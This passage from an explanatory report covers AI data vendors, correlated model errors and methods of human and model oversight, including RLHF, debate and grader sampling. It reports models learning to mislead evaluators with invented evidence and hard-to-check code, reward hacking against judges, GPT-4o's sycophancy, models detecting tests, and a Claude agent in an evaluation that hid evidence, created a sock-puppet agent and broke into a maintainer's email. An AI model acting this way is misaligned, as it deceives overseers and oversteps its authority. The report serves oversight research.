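This has become a political issue because some of the later customers are Chinese. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("Billionaires of the AI market fall out over Mercor", December 4, 2026) summarizes a Forbes report that founders of Micro1 and Scale criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients.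 Foody confirmed that Mercor has such clients but denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics compete with Mercor, which had tried to hire Micro1's staff ten months earlier.

Mercor earns little from Chinese clients so far. Foody puts their share of revenue at under 1 percent, while the newsletter Roko's Basilisk puts it at about 2 percent for the second quarter of 2026. At the June rate, those shares come to less than $20 million and about $40 million a year. The newsletter reports that AfterQuery, a smaller American vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that RL environments contributed a great deal to both developers' recent models.

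A rough estimate puts the six largest Chinese labs' spending with American vendors at $500 million a year. Forbes got it from two data-labeling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers more than RL environments, as EconoTimes points out.

If American vendors stopped selling to China, Chinese developers would probably pay more or wait longer for some kinds of data, but they would have other suppliers. Chinese investors are backing local vendors that aim to charge less than American ones. According to Huxiu, one of them, UniPat, was in talks in September for a $300 million investment at a $2.5 billion valuation, when it was less than a year old.

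### Shared mistakes

Developers that use the same vendor may also get the same errors in their data. Suppose a vendor's accountants all learned a tax rule that has since changed. Their rubrics for two developers both reward applying the old rule, so both models learn it. A user who asks one model to check the other's answer then finds that they agree, and misses the error.

If two models each get 5 percent of tax questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25 percent of questions. If 2 of those 5 percentage points instead come from mistakes in rubrics that the same accountants wrote for both models, both will be wrong on about 2.1 percent of questions, more than eight times as many, even though each model's error rate is still 5 percent.

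Models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models shared an architecture or developer, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they shared neither.

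The study didn't test whether data vendors cause these shared errors, and outsiders would struggle to do so because developers rarely disclose which vendor supplied which data. Models could also share errors because developers pretrain on much of the same web text, and some train on one another's outputs. Faulty tests can also make errors look more alike than they are. When a test's official answer is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. This could partly explain why more accurate models appear to share more errors.

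A developer could test whether models share mistakes because their training data came from the same vendor. It could buy two separate batches of tasks on the same subjects from each of two vendors, then train a copy of the same model on each batch. If copies trained on one vendor's batches shared more mistakes than copies trained on different vendors' batches, the vendor would be a likely cause. Experts who work for both vendors would make this difference smaller, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out shared annotators as a cause.

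### Vendors that also write the tests

Mercor has a conflict of interest because it both sells training data and publishes the APEX tests of professional work. Developers whose models score low have a reason to buy more data from Mercor, and to buy again if their scores then rise. Mercor has a similar arrangement with ordinary companies. According to Riley, it builds each one a custom benchmark, then uses the results as the starting point for further training.

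The main safeguard Mercor describes for APEX is keeping test prompts private, or "held out", so that developers can't train on them. In December 2025, Mercor expanded the held-out set from 200 tasks to 400. Keeping the prompts private prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but Mercor knows what the tests contain and could sell training tasks that closely resemble them.

This could happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose the bankers who wrote the test always deduct points for an unexplained discount rate, and they also write training tasks. A model trained on those tasks learns to explain its discount rates, which raises its APEX score more than its usefulness to a bank whose staff care about something else. There is no public evidence that Mercor has tailored its training data to APEX.

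Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* has a similar conflict of interest, because Mercor could sell tests or datasets to fill any gap it finds. Mercor matched the prompts in 29 benchmarks with a US government list of 18,797 work tasks and found at least five prompts for only 924 of the tasks, or about 5 percent. It estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

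Mercor required the other benchmarks to have at least 25 public tasks, but made an exception for APEX because it could read APEX's private prompts itself. It discloses that the map also leaves out tests that models already do well on and caps the number of tests for each group of jobs, and it warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The finding may well be broadly right, since most popular benchmarks concentrate on software and research.

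An outside organization could reduce this conflict of interest by writing and holding the private prompts and hiring experts who don't work on Mercor's training projects. Researchers could also compare Mercor's customers with other developers on APEX and on independent tests of the same work. This was difficult in July 2025, when Mercor claimed all five leading AI labs as customers, but Meta has since left. If Meta's new models match rivals on independent tests of office work but score lower on APEX, Mercor's customers may be getting an advantage on APEX that doesn't carry over to real jobs.

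## Human judgments as a means of oversight

Developers also use human judgments to check whether a model is honest and safe. Some of these judgments come from vendors' contractors and others from the developer's own staff. Developers use them at five points. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes most of these points for ChatGPT. The quantities in the table are rough estimates.

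| Where people judge | What they decide | How many judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Which answer is better, or what a good answer must contain | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Written principles | How the model should behave, especially when two aims conflict | One document |
| Safety test cases | Which situations are dangerous and what counts as a bad response | Hundreds to thousands |
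| Checks on model graders | Whether the grader marked an output correctly | A few hundred for each kind of task |
| Review before release | Whether the model is fit to release | A few testers' opinions and one decision |

Only training rewards need human judgments in large numbers. A few people can write a set of principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's list for Constitutional AI, though one badly chosen sentence in them can affect a great many answers. Checking a grader doesn't take many labels either. If the grader is wrong about 10 percent of the time, experts who recheck 400 of its marks can measure its error rate to within 3 percentage points.

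Suppose a model lies to users in 1 percent of conversations. Someone who reads 300 random conversations has a 95 percent chance of coming across at least one lie. A reader who recognizes only half of the lies has to read 600 conversations for the same chance of catching one, and reading more doesn't help someone who can't recognize any of them.

Finding rare faults requires far more reading. If the model lies in one conversation in 100,000, a reader has to read about 300,000 conversations to have the same chance of encountering a lie. At two minutes per conversation and Mercor's average rate, that would cost $900,000. A large developer can afford that, but it may have much more trouble finding readers who would recognize the lie.

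Adding readers also helps little if they all miss the same things. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives a formula for the random error in a panel's combined verdict:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.5, a panel of 100 judges is only about as good as two independent ones. In one study, the best three-model panel was right 89.61 percent of the time, and the best single model 89.55 percent. Human annotators' errors are also highly correlated when they paste in answers from the same chatbot or learned the same mistaken rule at the same vendor.

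### Training a model to please fallible judges

InstructGPT's training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects models when people make mistakes in judging their answers. They used two small models, each with 7 billion weights. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems.

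For the questions, the reward came from a model trained on human judgments. One version used judgments of arguments about such passages, and another used general preferences from the public website ChatbotArena. There weren't enough human judgments of programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The substitute correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

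The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
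| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. With the specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

After RLHF, the first model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 27 percent of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58 percent for the program written before RLHF. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded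 correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less.

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had only three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge a program. The experiment is therefore good evidence about hurried evaluators, which many paid annotators are, but weaker evidence about experts with plenty of time. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time.

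*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a model as the judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. As training went on, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. This happened sooner with a weaker judge. A developer without the true answers would have seen only the rising rewards and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

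### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

A similar problem occurred in a real product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

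As a simplified example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer one point more than a flattering answer, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the flattering answer two points more. The flattering answer scores higher overall once the user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, even if the main reward is as accurate as before.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks tested for it. It therefore had to choose between the good results and a few testers' unease, and it released the model because the users in the trial liked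 it.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In this case, a few skilled testers were more useful than far more ordinary users. The users accurately reported what they liked, but a person who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant can't easily tell from one conversation that the model praises every plan. The testers had used many versions of the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

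One success doesn't show how reliable such testers are. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they object to half of all updates, their objection to this one is weak evidence of a problem. The testers were also OpenAI's own staff, so the episode is evidence for the value of expert judgment but not of buying it from a vendor.

### When the model knows more than the grader

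OpenAI's testers knew what a good answer looked like, but in some technical fields the people who write the answer key may now be less capable than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33.

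The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. After they removed the faulty physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47 to 79 percent.

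As a model improves, its disagreements with an expert are more likely to be the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert is right 90 percent of the time, the model is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model 14 percent of the time. If the model's accuracy rises to 98 percent, that share rises to 84 percent.

This is a good reason to recheck the answer key, though rechecking only the disagreements would miss any mistakes that the expert and the model share. It doesn't justify trusting the model automatically, because a reviewer who always deferred to the stronger party would also defer to a model that was lying. The physicists could redo their calculations and find the mistake without having to trust Astra, but two lawyers who disagree with a model about whether to settle a case may have no calculation to redo.

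### Giving human graders help

One way to keep people useful is to have a model help them check other models' work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) mentions CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of such work. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

In their own experiment at Google DeepMind, dividing the work gave better results. An AI system with web search and people recruited through Prolific both judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for an average person and 80.6 percent for a majority vote.

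The AI answered each question 50 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 71.3 percent. When people decided those 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved average accuracy. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. With this evidence and a majority vote, people got 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences right, and the combined system reached 91.3 percent.

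Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped more when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem. On 122 items that the AI was unsure about, showing people its two best answers helped considerably when the AI was right and hardly at all when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the difficulty as helping people who work with a system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

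The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of people in a later round, average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The search results and passages no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. So help that works for novices may make experts less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so dividing the work could help somewhat less on new ones.

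### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their subject and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

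People who judged alone were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. In another group, people could question a single adviser that argued for one answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. With roughly 100 people in each group, the judges' 57.6 percent accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so they may still have done no better than chance. They also started about 10 points below the other groups, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

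An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

The studies agree less about models as judges. In the COVID-19 study, models given the background and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people. The models may simply have learned the facts in pretraining. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. In *SLMJury*, no debate among small models did better than the strongest of those models working alone.

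Rhetoric can also sway the people judging a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression, without inventing any evidence. Among 369 participants, this moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

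Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training a model to win debates selects for whatever sways the judge, so the effect could be larger in practice.

Kenton and colleagues did train models this way. After the model solved a mathematics problem, a second copy wrote a critique, and the weaker judge read both. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic got 1 − r. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the small gain.

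This worked only with a limit on the length of critiques (the longest tested was 150 words). Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Someone still has to notice failures like this, where one side wins for the wrong reasons. The limit fixed this failure, but it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors in full.

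Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

### Breaking the work into parts

In theory, debate needs very little of a person's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that reading a tiny part of a debate can be enough to judge it. Suppose a model adds up a million invoices and another model disputes the total. The first model splits the invoices in half and gives a subtotal for each half. The second picks the half whose subtotal it disputes, and they repeat this on that half. After 20 rounds only one invoice is left, and an accountant can check it in a minute.

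This depends on the last step having a clear answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some parts of a difficult research question require judgment, however finely people divide it. Its example is deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether a new model is scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of it). Experts may disagree about this, and one wrong answer could undermine the whole safety argument. Dividing the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

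Small errors also add up. If a lease review has 20 parts and a lawyer judges each one correctly 98 percent of the time, all 20 judgments are right in only 67 percent of reviews. But judging a task in parts can protect people from the model's influence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers showed no sign of relying too much on the model.

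### Checking model graders against expert samples

A developer can also let a model do the grading and have experts check a sample. Suppose a grader reads 10,000 legal memos and passes 80 percent of them. Lawyers recheck 200 memos that passed and 200 that failed. They reject 15 percent of the first group and accept 10 percent of the second. The best estimate of the share of good memos is then

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70

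The margin of error is about 4 points. If each memo takes two and a half hours to check, the 400 checks cost $90,000 at Mercor's average rate.

The estimate is valid only for memos like those in the sample. Suppose the developer then trains the model against this grader until 95 percent of its memos pass, and the model learns to write bad memos that pass. With the old error rates, the developer would estimate that 81 percent of the memos are good. But if lawyers would now reject 40 percent of the memos that pass, about 58 percent are actually good. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge became less reliable in this way when it had no critic.

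The developer therefore needs a new sample after each substantial round of training, which is still cheap compared with having experts grade everything. But sampling only works if the lawyers can spot the tricks that got past the grader, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest they will need more than a few minutes for each memo.

### Christiano's warning and the case for model graders

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto warning about an AI takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and people couldn't stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" and puts the chance at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

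Part of the argument is that training rewards a model for a high score, which isn't the same as making it want to help, and that models are learning to game the score. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's main example, an evaluation of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute earlier that year. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer, who was supposed to be a check on the agent, stood in the way, it hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

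Christiano also warned that models can detect when people are testing them and change their behavior (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a tester may judge every response correctly and still learn little about how the model will behave after release.

According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

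The experiments support the claim that models learn to exploit their graders, but they don't show that this will lead to a takeover. A takeover would also require models that pursue goals over long periods and can defeat attempts to stop them. Christiano's odds are his personal judgment about whether those conditions will be met.

Developers have strong practical reasons to replace hired raters with principles and model graders. Kenton and colleagues point out that a model judge can grade many kinds of work without anyone building a new grader for each, and can weigh conflicting aims. They think using each generation of models to judge the next is a natural way for AI to develop. A model judge can also grade more outputs than any workforce could read. Developers can apply a revised principle everywhere at once, whereas thousands of contractors would have to learn it and might interpret it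 differently.

Model judges can also be more accurate than human ones. The AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' experiment beat the average person by more than 12 points. But the experiment used ordinary answers from Gemini, which had not been trained to fool that fact-checker. Once a model is trained to satisfy a judge, the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on that model's answers.

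Wen and colleagues showed that hired raters have the same weakness. None of these experiments made the useful comparison, which would be to train one copy of a model to please people and another to please a model judge, on the same task, and see which judge fails first. A mixture of human and model judges may be hardest to fool, since an answer would have to exploit the different weaknesses of both at once.

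### What people would still have to do

Even if models do all the routine grading, people still have to write the principles, check the graders and decide whether to release the model. Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved. People may still notice things that models miss. They are also the authority on what they want, and their values change. Finally, a model might sabotage the grading, so people need a way to check it without trusting another model.

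Writing principles and approving releases also require authority that a contractor doesn't have. A physician can say whether an answer about a drug is dangerous, but medical training doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept or whose values a chatbot should follow. If a few of the developer's employees make those choices, human oversight comes mostly from the company that profits from the model.

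Checking the graders will get harder as models improve. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert answers to become harder to collect, and the physicists' corrected solutions in *TheoPhysEval* are an early sign of this. For some questions, experts may have to judge whether a model's evidence is sound when they can't produce the answer themselves.

Good judgments also have to be able to change the outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had a well-founded suspicion but no measurement to support it, and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases when people's impressions point to problems such as deception or unreliability, even if trials with users look good. That commitment will be tested when a few testers say that a model feels wrong while a competitor is about to release a better one.
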